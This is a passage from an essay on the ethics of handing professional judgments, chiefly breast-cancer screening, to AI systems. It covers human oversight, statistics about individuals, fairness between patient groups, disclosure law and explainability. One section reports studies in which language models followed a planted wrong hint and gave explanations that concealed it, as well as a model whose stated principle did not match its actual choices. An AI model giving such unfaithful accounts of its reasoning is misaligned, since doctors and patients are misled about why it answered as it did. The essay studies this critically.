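The reply is right in principle but easy to apply too narrowly. A skill can improve results even if the professional rarely uses it, because someone has to work when the system is down and recognise when it has begun to fail. Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on skill. In the example of the 1,000 patients, two professionals who were each right 80% of the time could raise overall accuracy from 88% to 92% by overruling the system when both disagreed with it. If relying on the system had reduced each professional's accuracy to 70%, overruling it in the same way would lower overall accuracy to 86%.

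A hospital in that position could drop the check and accept 88%, or restore the doctors' skills and get 92%. Restoring them might mean having doctors read some cases without AI, which takes time and could lead to more mistakes in those cases. Whether the extra four percentage points justify this depends on how serious the errors are and how long the advantage would last, since a system that improved beyond 94% would leave even the skilled doctors with nothing to add. Froomkin and colleagues worry about who would label the data for future machines, which is another reason to keep some experts, but not to have one check every patient's result.

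### When a check is part of care

A professional who checks a system is taking care if the check can be expected to do more good than harm. Sometimes this is obvious without statistics. A doctor who sees that the scan belongs to another patient, or a lawyer who cannot find a cited case, should overrule the system immediately. In less obvious cases, a professional's confidence is weak evidence that the system is wrong, because people in the experiments often rejected correct advice. Berz is right that a doctor who departs from a superior system's output is not automatically negligent, but a doctor who often does so without tracking the results exposes patients to an unmeasured risk.

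A human check adds nothing if the doctor approves every output, because the results are exactly those of the system. Such a check can be worse than openly leaving the decision to the system, because the hospital may believe the doctor is catching errors and skip audits it would otherwise have carried out. A check can also do harm, as when a professional who is less accurate than the system has the last word in every disagreement. Patients may value a doctor's attention for reasons other than accuracy, but if that attention doesn't reduce errors, the hospital should not describe it to them as a safeguard against mistakes.

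After the missed cancer, the breast-screening clinic might require a radiologist to look at every scan the system has cleared. The easiest way would be to show the radiologist each scan with the word "clear" beside it and ask for approval. That is close to the arrangement in Dratsch's study, where radiologists did so badly, and because only about one cleared scan in a thousand contains a cancer, approving would quickly become a habit. The clinic would probably do better to mix the highest-scoring cleared scans with flagged ones and have a radiologist read them all without seeing the system's verdict. Either arrangement would satisfy a rule that a professional must review the output, but only the second would give the radiologist a fair chance of finding a tumour the system had missed.

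## Whether average accuracy satisfies a duty owed to one person

The woman whose cancer the clinic missed could accept every figure about its system and still object. The clinic owed a duty of care to her, and the law's concern, as Berz puts it, "is not with the average, but with the particular". The figures show only that the system does better across a population. Even if fewer women came to harm than if radiologists had read the scans, she was not one of those who gained, and a radiologist might have seen her tumour. Better results for other patients do not show that the clinic took care of her.

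### Whether group figures apply to one person

The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar objection in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes. Suppose that 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again. Allport thought it a fallacy to conclude that any one of them has an 80% chance of doing so. In his view, each is either certain to offend again or certain not to, depending on "the pattern of his life", and anyone who knew all the causes at work in that life could say which.

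Allport may be right about the causes, but nobody who has to decide about the boy knows them all. If they know only that he comes from a broken home, 80% is the best estimate they have. They can improve it by learning more about him, but they will still need to know how other boys with the same characteristics turned out.

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill gave much the same reply in 1952 to doctors who said that every patient is unique. If that ruled out statistics, he wrote, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well". A doctor would have no reason to expect a treatment that helped earlier patients to help the next one. The clinic's radiologists also learned to recognise tumours from other women's scans, so a patient who asks for a radiologist still relies on other patients' cases.

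Grove and Meehl imagine a patient whose doctor recommends a dangerous operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die from it, and the doctor replies that the patient is unique and should not want to be a mere statistic. Nobody would be satisfied with that answer. They think the appeal to uniqueness is persuasive because of an assumption few people would defend openly, that a doctor who attends to the individual will know exactly what is going to happen, in which case the doctor could simply tell the patient.

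In their other example, a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette with a choice of two six-chambered revolvers, one holding one live round and the other five. Anyone who wanted to live would choose the first, even though the game is played only once. Someone choosing on the prisoner's behalf would owe them the same choice, and would have chosen well even if the gun fired. Frequencies can therefore guide a decision made for one person. The revolvers are an easy case, however, because the prisoner knows everything relevant about them. A patient belongs to many groups, and each may have a different success rate.

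### One person with several probabilities

A reference class is the group of similar cases from which someone takes a probability. Grove and Meehl accept that choosing one is a real problem, and illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. They start with the figure for 75-year-old white men. The figure rose because Meehl had a damaged heart valve, fell because he was not overweight, walked five miles a day and had given up smoking, and rose again because part of his heart muscle had thickened. Each figure is correct for the group it describes.

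The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with enough cases to give a stable figure. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory because stability is a matter of degree. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer people, which is why Burgess could not group prisoners by their full records.

Reichenbach's rule can also fail to pick out one group. Suppose a man of 72 who exercises every day is considering an operation. It has succeeded for 60% of patients over 70 and 85% of patients who exercise daily. His hospital has operated on only four people who fit both descriptions, and succeeded with three. A surgeon could put his chance of success at 60%, 85% or 75%. The surgeon might argue that fitness matters more than age for this operation, but that is a medical claim and needs its own evidence.

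Defining probability differently does not remove the difficulty. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects the main theories of probability, not only the one that equates probabilities with frequencies. Jonathan Fuller has proposed treating probabilities about individual patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) that the real problem is deciding which objective considerations to use. For example, a surgeon who is "75% confident" still has to explain why the figure is not 60%.

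None of this favours the professional over the system, since the professional must also compare the patient with some group of earlier patients, and often does so without saying which. A clinic with many patients can test its choice. If two systems give very different risks to the same 2,000 women, the clinic can count how many develop cancer and see which system's estimates were further from the actual number. But the clinic should not cite whichever average suits it. If it has reliable figures for patients like the woman with the missed cancer, it should use those rather than its overall error rate when deciding how to read her scan.

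### Why courts distrust bare statistics

Courts are often unwilling to decide what happened to one person from figures about a group. Philosophers discuss this using L. Jonathan Cohen's example of a rodeo. In one version, 1,000 people attend and only ten have paid. The organisers sue Alfred, who was in the crowd, and their only evidence is these numbers. There is a 99% chance that he did not pay, far more than a civil claim requires, but it seems wrong to make him pay damages. The same evidence would succeed against everyone else there, including the ten who paid. This is bare statistical evidence, which shows how common something is in a group but not what a particular member did.

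Berz finds a similar reluctance in English cases about causation. In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), which concerned oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury, the court considered whether showing that a drug had doubled the risk would be enough to prove causation. If 10 women in 100,000 would suffer an injury without the drug and 25 suffer it with the drug, the drug accounts for 15 of the 25 injuries, or 60%, so it probably caused any given one. If the drug less than doubles the risk, it accounts for less than half of the injuries.

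In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a case about the asbestos-related cancer mesothelioma, Lord Phillips wrote that data on exposure were "not a satisfactory basis for making findings of causation" as long as science could not explain how the disease arises. Courts have also used Bradford Hill's criteria for judging whether a statistical link is causal, such as whether the link is strong, consistent and biologically plausible.

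Berz argues that tests of medical AI should likewise produce reasons that doctors and courts can apply to a particular case, as well as good figures. But choosing a treatment differs from deciding a lawsuit, because a court that rules against Alfred declares that he did something wrong and takes his money, whereas a doctor who chooses a drug by its success rate does not accuse the patient of anything. A court that lacks proof can also dismiss the claim, but a doctor has no such neutral option, because withholding treatment has its own success rate. If one drug cures 80% of patients and another cures 50%, a doctor who refuses to rely on percentages still has to prescribe one of them or neither.

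The same difference applies to legal strategy. If 70% of claims like a client's have failed at trial, a lawyer should take that into account when advising on a settlement. But the other side could not ask the judge to dismiss the claim on the ground that most similar claims fail. The figure helps the client decide whether to settle, but it does not show that this claim lacks merit.

The courts' reluctance is more relevant when someone uses a prediction against the person it describes. A parole board that keeps a man in prison because men with similar records often reoffend imposes a serious burden on him for something he has not done. The board also has a duty to protect the public, so it cannot justify the decision to him as a doctor could, by saying it chose what was best for him.

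### When a system is worse for some clients

A client has a stronger complaint if the system is known to do worse for people like them. Suppose that a professional errs in 20% of cases in every group of clients. A system errs in 8% of cases in a group that makes up 90% of clients, and in 28% of cases among the other 10%. Its overall error rate is (0.9 × 8%) + (0.1 × 28%) = 10%, half the professional's. For 1,000 clients, the possible policies produce these numbers of errors:

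| | Larger group (900 clients) | Smaller group (100 clients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional for everyone | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| System for everyone | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| System for the larger group only | 72 | 20 | 92 |

The comparison with the professional matters more than the gap between the groups. If the professional erred in 30% of the smaller group's cases, the system would help that group too, and withholding it because it worked even better for others would harm the smaller group. But in the example, the system makes the smaller group worse off.

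If all errors are equally harmful, an aggregate view, which adds up harms and benefits across people, strongly favours using the system for everyone over keeping the professional. The larger group suffers 108 fewer errors and the smaller group eight more. Berz's objection to Hand's formula applies here too, because "the few are sacrificed for the many".

The smaller group can press this objection using contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon. As Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), the theory holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person affected. Contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint against each option, so small benefits to many people cannot together outweigh a great harm to one. For example, saving one person from a terminal illness takes priority over sparing any number of others a mild headache.

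The ex ante and ex post views differ on how to measure a complaint about risk. Suppose that a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. On the ex ante view, which Rüger attributes to Johann Frick, the strength of a complaint depends on the person's prospects before the outcome, which favours the second vaccine. On the ex post view, it depends on what actually happens. This favours the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children will die if they all get the second, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

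In the example of the two groups, the ex ante view clearly favours the system as long as nobody knows which group they are in, because each client then faces a 10% risk of an error with the system and a 20% risk with the professional.

Once people know their groups, a client in the smaller one can complain that the system raises their risk by eight percentage points, while a client in the larger one can complain that keeping the professional leaves their risk 12 points higher than it needs to be. The second complaint is stronger, so the comparison still favours the system, regardless of the size of the groups. If the system erred in 35% of the smaller group's cases, it would raise their risk by 15 points and their complaint would prevail, although the system's overall error rate would be only 10.7%. A contractualist who gave extra weight to whoever faces the higher risk could side with the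 smaller group even if the system raised their risk by less than 12 points.

The ex post view gives less guidance here. Some clients will suffer a serious error under either policy, and each will have an equally strong complaint. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a wider dilemma for contractualism. Contractualists find it hard to justify the risks that most public policies create if they consider actual outcomes, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their view differs from cost-benefit analysis.

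### Whether a clinic can benefit from not knowing

Rüger objects to the ex ante view partly because it makes people's ignorance of their groups matter. If a policy is easier to justify before people know their groups, a clinic might seem to have a reason not to find out. In one of Rüger's examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose glass will crack and disfigure the occupants. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5.

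If everyone can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists would save that person. Suppose instead the boxes are opaque. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of losing 10 points, an expected loss of about 0.38. If he shoots at the others, each has a 25 in 26 chance of losing half a point, an expected loss of about 0.48. The ex ante view therefore favours letting one person die. Rüger cannot see why opaque boxes should make that acceptable.

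Frick's discussion of a vaccine gives a partial answer for the clinic. The vaccine will not work for some children, who could be identified only by a very expensive test. Frick thinks it is justifiable to go ahead without the test because there are limits on what anyone must spend to find out. By that reasoning, a clinic would have no excuse if a cheap audit would have shown which patients the system served badly.

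Other contractualists have tried to improve on both views. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by what people know. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under. Either approach would make it harder for a clinic to weaken a patient's complaint by failing to investigate. A policy that was justifiable in advance may also leave the people it harms owed compensation, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why.

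### Using the system for only some clients

The smaller group's best argument is that the clinic could use the system for the larger group and keep a professional for the smaller one. This third policy makes 92 errors per 1,000 clients, fewer than either of the others, and leaves nobody worse off than they were with the professional. If the clinic can tell the groups apart and afford to keep the professional, it cannot justify using the system for the smaller group by citing the benefit to the larger group, which would get that benefit anyway.

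*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) defends this approach for some medical systems. One of its examples is a University of Cambridge tool that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. The tool's developers used data on almost a million women and left men out. Only about one man has breast cancer for every hundred women, and the disease differs enough between the sexes that predictions based on women's data could mislead men. Waiting for enough data on men would have kept the tool from women without helping any man.

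Skin cancer is a harder case, because the patients who might be excluded have often suffered discrimination, which may partly explain why data about them are missing. Google trained the model behind its DermAssist app on 16,530 samples, only 46 of them from people with the darkest skin type. Vandersluis and Savulescu do not know whether the app harms dark-skinned patients. If it does them more harm than good but greatly benefits light-skinned patients, they would offer it only to light-skinned patients while developers urgently collected more data. They would also require developers to be open about the exclusion and give the excluded patients easier access to human diagnosis. If the app gave dark-skinned patients more false alarms but still helped them overall, they would offer it to everyone, with accurate figures for each group.

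They admit that companies might build a product for the majority and never finish the rest, so they want regulators to enforce the plan. They also accept that clinics may find it hard to identify the patients a system serves badly. If the clinic in the example put 10% of each group in the wrong category, it would make about 104 errors per 1,000 clients, four more than if it used the system for everyone, although the smaller group would suffer about 21 errors instead of 28. Selective use gives the lowest total only if the clinic misplaces fewer than about 7% of clients.

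At that point the aggregate view and the smaller group's interests conflict. When a clinic cannot reliably exclude the people a system would harm, Vandersluis and Savulescu would delay the system for everyone until it works reasonably well for those people. In the example, delay would mean 100 more errors per 1,000 clients to spare the smaller group eight errors. That is hard to defend, though it would be easier if the system's errors were deadly for the smaller group and only inconvenient for the larger one.

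### Being judged by a formula

Some people object to being judged by a formula even when it treats them no worse than a professional would. In a 1979 article, Dawes recalls overhearing a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on "mere numbers", without an interview, and ask, "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" Dawes answers that they can't, and that an interview wouldn't have told them either. He points out that her grades summed up three and a half years of work, far more than anyone could learn in a half-hour interview. He thinks fairness matters more than meeting face to face. Some of the worst doctors, he adds, read no medical journals but talk to their patients at length and grieve at their funerals.

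The department could learn little about her from the numbers. At Dawes's own university, a formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with later staff ratings of students, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with about 0.2 for the admissions committee's predictions. The formula was more accurate than the committee, but both were weak, and an applicant could reasonably resent anyone who treated its score as a full account of her abilities.

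She might also ask the department to make exceptions for unusual talent. Dawes warns that admitting someone with a low score means rejecting someone with a higher score, who might have shown an equal talent if anyone had looked. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how he tested this. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed a cut-off, but secretly included some who had failed it and seemed to have special strengths. The committee rated none of them highly enough for a chance of admission, because applicants above the cut-off had comparable strengths. This shows that the cut-off excluded nobody the committee would have admitted, but not that the applicants who failed it would have done badly as students.

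The department later told applicants the formula and the chance of admission each score gave them. Some people called this dehumanising, but Dawes and colleagues considered it more ethical because applicants with no chance could avoid the fee and the disappointment.

One participant in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of automated decisions, thought it might be unfair to judge a man by comparing him with others, because "he isn't the same person". Some participants were more comfortable with judging a person by his own past. One accepted that a computer had refused a loan to someone whose existing debts suggested he could not repay it. But even that judgment assumes that people who have struggled with debt tend to do so again.

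Philosophers discuss this complaint as a right to be treated as an individual. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that if generalising about people violates this right, the objection applies to all algorithmic decisions. It also reports Frederick Schauer's reply that a more precise test, such as an exam instead of a crude category, still generalises. People who seem to object to generalisation may object only to generalisations that are too crude. Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that predicting from group probabilities inevitably violates the right, and suggest that fairness between groups can at least spread the resulting harms and benefits proportionally. But if every such prediction violates the right, a doctor's does too, and the right gives a patient no reason to prefer the doctor to an automated system.

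The right to be an exception is more useful if it concerns how much a decision-maker finds out about a person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that decision-makers should take appropriate care to rule out that someone is an exception before applying a rule. Part of this is individualisation, which means considering all of a person's circumstances instead of a few facts. According to the paper, this is hard to do perfectly, but a professional can ask whether the procedure leaves out relevant information about the client that would be easy to obtain.

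By this standard, using software to read the woman's scan did not in itself mean that the breast-screening clinic treated her as a mere average. The software examined an image of her own body, which is more specific to her than a rule based on her age. But suppose the clinic knew that the software often missed tumours in dense breast tissue, and had records showing that she had such tissue. If it still relied on the software because its average accuracy was good, it would have ignored a fact it knew about her that directly affected her risk.

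## What clients are owed besides a correct answer

Nearly all the women whose scans the system cleared had no cancer, so the clinic's letters to them were correct. But the letters gave no reasons. Suppose they also left out the fact that only software had checked the scans. Many critics of delegation think a professional owes clients more than accuracy, and that the clinic failed even the women whose letters were correct.

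### Whether a reliable process is reason enough

The American Bar Association's Model Rules require lawyers to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions about it. Patients expect something similar from doctors, especially after a mistake. If a doctor explains a diagnosis, the patient can point out a wrong assumption and a colleague can spot an error, but neither can check the reasoning behind software that reports only "clear."

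Defenders of opaque systems reply that doctors have often used treatments they couldn't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet sure how lithium steadies mood. Patients were right to take both, because there was good evidence that they worked. Mistaken explanations have also done harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that cutting out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that women lived as long after less drastic surgery. A surgeon in 1950 could have sincerely given a patient this clear but mistaken reason for the operation.

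On this view, even the neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk was not defective, because its predictions held for patients who received the usual intensive care. The mistake would have been to use those predictions to decide whom to send home without first testing that use.

This reply works well for mechanisms but less well for individual decisions. A psychiatrist who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why a particular patient should take it, perhaps because her kidneys are healthy and two other drugs have failed. Similarly, the clinic could tell a woman how often the system misses cancers, how her scan scored and why the clinic sends only higher-scoring scans to a radiologist. Those are reasons to rely on the result, though they do not explain how the software reached it.

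Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that such reasons can be enough for belief. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe a system's result if the process that produced it is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known answers, checks that the results are not an artefact of the model, the record of earlier uses and the judgment of experts. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency could replace this evidence, because if a second program displays the workings of the first, the doctor needs some reason to trust the second. That objection applies to most tools that try to explain a neural network, but not to a points score like Burgess's, which anyone can follow on paper.

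### Explanations produced after the fact

In *Science* in 2021, Babic, Gerke and colleagues distinguished interpretable systems, whose actual rule a person can follow, from explainable ones, in which an opaque model makes the predictions and a simpler model, fitted to its outputs, supplies the explanation. They point out that the simpler model cannot match the opaque one perfectly, since if it did, the opaque one would be unnecessary.

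A simple model used to explain an opaque one can mislead even when the two closely agree. Suppose a hospital sends its most worrying cases to a particular scanner, and the opaque model has learned to flag images from that scanner. A simple model that flags large tumours might agree with it on 95 patients out of 100, because most patients sent to that scanner have large tumours. The doctor would then read that the system flagged a patient because of her tumour's size, when the cause was the scanner. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation, and that a false account of a decision can hinder an investigation when something goes wrong.

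They would put more weight on clinical trials than on explanations, except when resources are scarce. If a system's predictions decide which patients get one of a hospital's few dialysis machines, they would accept some loss of accuracy for a rule everyone can inspect. The exception makes sense, because a patient who is refused a machine can't be told that the decision was made for her benefit.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a system's reasoning. It can help doctors learn how the system behaves, make the doctor and system more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* also argues that doctors may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate one they can't, and that the more accurate system has no benefit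 if they don't use it. Both replies depend on how doctors behave, so a hospital could test them.

### What language models say about their own answers

A doctor can ask a language model why it gave an answer, but the reply is more text from the same model and might not describe what produced the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on a hundred questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then added a hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. In most of these explanations, a doctor would have seen a medical argument for an answer that the model had probably taken from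 the hint.

The researchers also deleted details that the models had cited in their reasoning, one at a time, and only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. In a similar test of six mostly smaller models, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) found that 23% did. These numbers are weaker evidence against the models' stated reasons than they seem. A doctor who diagnoses meningitis from a fever, a stiff neck and a rash might keep the diagnosis if any one of them were missing, even though all three were reasons for it. Right answers often have several findings to support them, which could also explain why deletions in Bolla and colleagues' test changed wrong answers more often than right ones (40% against 21%). Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the models reached many right answers by shortcuts and justified them afterwards.

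Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a patient who differed in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

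(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 0.3. Across 18 models the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is some evidence against the claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers.

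However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Explanations can also persuade people without helping them judge. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with advice from a system that was right ten times in twelve. When a language model explained the advice, correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. Without an explanation, the gain was 8.6 points and the loss 14.6. The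 explanations did more good than harm because the system was usually right, and on these figures they would do so with any system that was right more than about 58% of the time. But they worked by making people more willing to agree with the system, whether or not it was right.

Doctors were harder to mislead. In a separate task, wrong advice did not mislead 153 primary care physicians, and they did best with the prediction alone, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a different result among 101 radiologists. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no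 explanation. Part of the second gap may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not.

A radiologist can check a model's reasoning against the image, but the clinic's patients cannot. If the clinic attached a fluent explanation to each letter, the women would probably become more confident without learning why the software had cleared their scans.

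### Whose priorities a recommendation follows

Professionals can accept the same reliable prediction and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may not be infected. The doctors disagree about which risk is worse.

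A system that recommends a treatment has to weigh survival against side effects, and it may do so without anyone noticing. Suppose one cancer treatment gives a patient 24 months on average with severe side effects, and another gives 15 months with mild ones. A system that ranks treatments by survival recommends the first. But if the patient thinks a month with mild side effects is worth 0.9 of a healthy month, the second treatment gives her the equivalent of 13.5 healthy months. The first is better for her only if she values a month with severe side effects at more than about 0.56 of a healthy one (13.5 ÷ 24). The right ranking depends on how she values those months, which isn't in her medical records.

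The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this objection to IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments by how long patients survived without the disease. McDougall wanted "value-flexible" systems, in which the patient's priorities shape the ranking from the start. *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* replies that McDougall confuses evidence-based advice with decision-making. On this view, Watson supplies evidence, and the patient and doctor remain free to choose the second-ranked treatment.

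Patients are free to question a recommended treatment, but they may not realise they have a reason to. If the doctor explains that the treatments are ranked by survival, the patient can say that she cares more about staying well enough to work. But if the screen shows only one recommended treatment, she may take it for the medically correct answer. Durán and Jongsma therefore propose that systems offer several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each.

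A system could also ask for the patient's priorities. The arithmetic is trivial once she puts a number on how a month of nausea compares with a month of health, but she may never have compared the two, and her answer could depend on how the question is worded. A single number also leaves out particular goals. A woman whose daughter is getting married in 18 months might choose the harsher treatment to be there, even if the milder one is better on average.

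Doctors face these difficulties too, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient may handle them worse than a program that can take longer. Babic and colleagues describe a decision aid for parents expecting an extremely premature baby. The parents and a neonatologist use it together to see how the uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. A cancer patient could likewise change her answers and see how the ranking changes. McDougall's objection is therefore strong against a system with one fixed goal, but much weaker against one that lets patients set the goal.

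The breast-screening clinic's software also has a fixed goal. If the clinic treats a missed cancer as ten times as bad as a false alarm, it follows up any woman whose estimated risk is above one in 11. A woman whose mother died of breast cancer might consider a miss fifty times as bad, and would want a follow-up at any risk above one in 51, or about 2%. If her estimated risk is 5%, the clinic sends her an all-clear, although by her own standards she needs another look. A radiologist's all-clear hides the same trade-off, but a clinic whose software produces a score can easily reveal it. The clinic could tell her the risk and let her ask for a second reading.

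### Whether clients must be told that a system decided

The leading British case on what patients must be told is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to make babies larger, and there was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, because she thought that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. In 1999 the baby's shoulders got stuck. He went without oxygen for several minutes and was born with severe disabilities.

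The UK Supreme Court held that the obstetrician should have told her. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives, a duty Berz describes as enabling patients to act for themselves. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Even a small risk can be material, such as the 1–2% risk of paralysis from surgery in *Chester v Afshar* (2004). The *Bolam* test does not decide whether a doctor should have disclosed a risk, so a doctor cannot defend silence by showing that other doctors would also have kept quiet.

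*Montgomery* concerned the risks of a birth, and it is less clear whether doctors must tell a patient who or what made a judgment about her. The law professor Glenn Cohen argued in 2020 that American doctors would generally not be liable for failing to mention that AI had helped them form a recommendation. Doctors draw on lectures, journals and conversations with colleagues without listing them for the patient. But Cohen thought the case for disclosure was stronger if the patient asks, if the system has an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care.

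The philosopher Joshua Hatherley went further in 2025 and rejected a general ethical duty to disclose. One of Hatherley's concerns is that disclosure could help hospitals and companies avoid responsibility for a badly used system by saying that the patient knew about it. That is a good reason not to treat a patient's signature as a waiver, but a hospital can tell patients about its software and still accept responsibility for it.

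Cohen's exceptions fit the breast-screening clinic well. The software alone decided that a scan was clear, and leaving those scans unread saved radiologists' time. The clinic could also disclose this in one sentence of its letter. The woman with the missed cancer could argue that a reading by a radiologist was a reasonable alternative and that the clinic should have told her about it. She would still have to persuade a court that this information was material, that she would have asked for a radiologist, and that the radiologist would probably have found her tumour. If she succeeded, she could win even if the clinic had chosen and tested the system carefully.

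Some American states have stopped leaving the question to the courts. Since January 2025, California clinics that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information have had to say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The notice therefore mainly warns patients that nobody has checked the message. Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients, whether or not a professional has reviewed the output. The Texas law fits the clinic better, because software that scores scans is not generative AI.

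Surveys suggest that many patients would consider their doctor's use of AI significant. The Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults in December 2022 how they would feel if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable. But 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. These views may have changed since then as people have used AI more. The difference between the two answers suggests that patients would learn little from a general notice that AI is used. They would need to know what the system does and whether a person checks its work.

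### Personal attention and the time for it

Some patients would still feel let down by a clinic that explained everything, asked about their priorities and told them about the software, because they want a person to have thought about them. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, ask what care looks like when a doctor deals with data as much as with people. One answer is that care includes attention to the patient for her own sake, which software can't supply however well it performs. Philosophers similarly distinguish trust from reliance. People rely on a thermometer, but they trust a doctor to take their vulnerability seriously and can feel betrayed if the doctor does not.

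Software can seem attentive. Afolabi and colleagues cite several studies in which patients found language models' medical answers empathetic and trustworthy. This may comfort some patients, particularly those whose doctor is rushed or cold. But patients' trust does not show that the models deserve it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, explanations of wrong advice often persuaded lay people.

The personal attention a professional owes depends on the task. A woman having a routine mammogram usually doesn't meet the radiologist who reads it, so she loses little attention if software reads it instead. She loses far more if the clinic also uses software to tell her that she has cancer. A bereaved client choosing how to settle an estate, or a patient deciding whether to stop treatment, may need someone to listen before they know what to ask a system.

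Supporters of delegation reply that it gives professionals more time to listen. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit, provide some evidence for this. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported in 2025 that its doctors had saved about 15,800 hours of writing over roughly 2.5 million visits. That is only about 23 seconds per visit, but the scribes may also have changed how doctors spent the rest of it. In the group's patient survey, 47% said their doctor had spent less time looking at the computer. However, the group was assessing its own programme, and delegating notes is a much smaller step than delegating a diagnosis.

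AI can also add to a doctor's work. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who arrive convinced of a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, so the doctor has to talk them out of it as well as find the right one.

The employer mostly decides whether patients get the time that delegation saves. When radiologists have less to read, as in the MASAI trial, a screening service can have them read other scans or spend more time with patients, or it can cut its payroll. Suppose a clinic's software clears 9,000 scans a year and a radiologist would have spent a minute on each. The clinic saves 150 hours, enough for 300 half-hour conversations with women it has called back. It might do more good by screening more women instead, but then it should not tell patients that the software has given its doctors more time for them.

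## Who answers when a delegated judgment causes harm

When a clinic's software clears a scan that shows a visible tumour, the patient cannot point to a person whose judgment failed, as she could if a radiologist had missed it. No doctor read the scan, the engineers who built the software never saw it, and the software cannot apologise or pay compensation. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a situation in which a system has caused harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it.

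### Why blame might find no one

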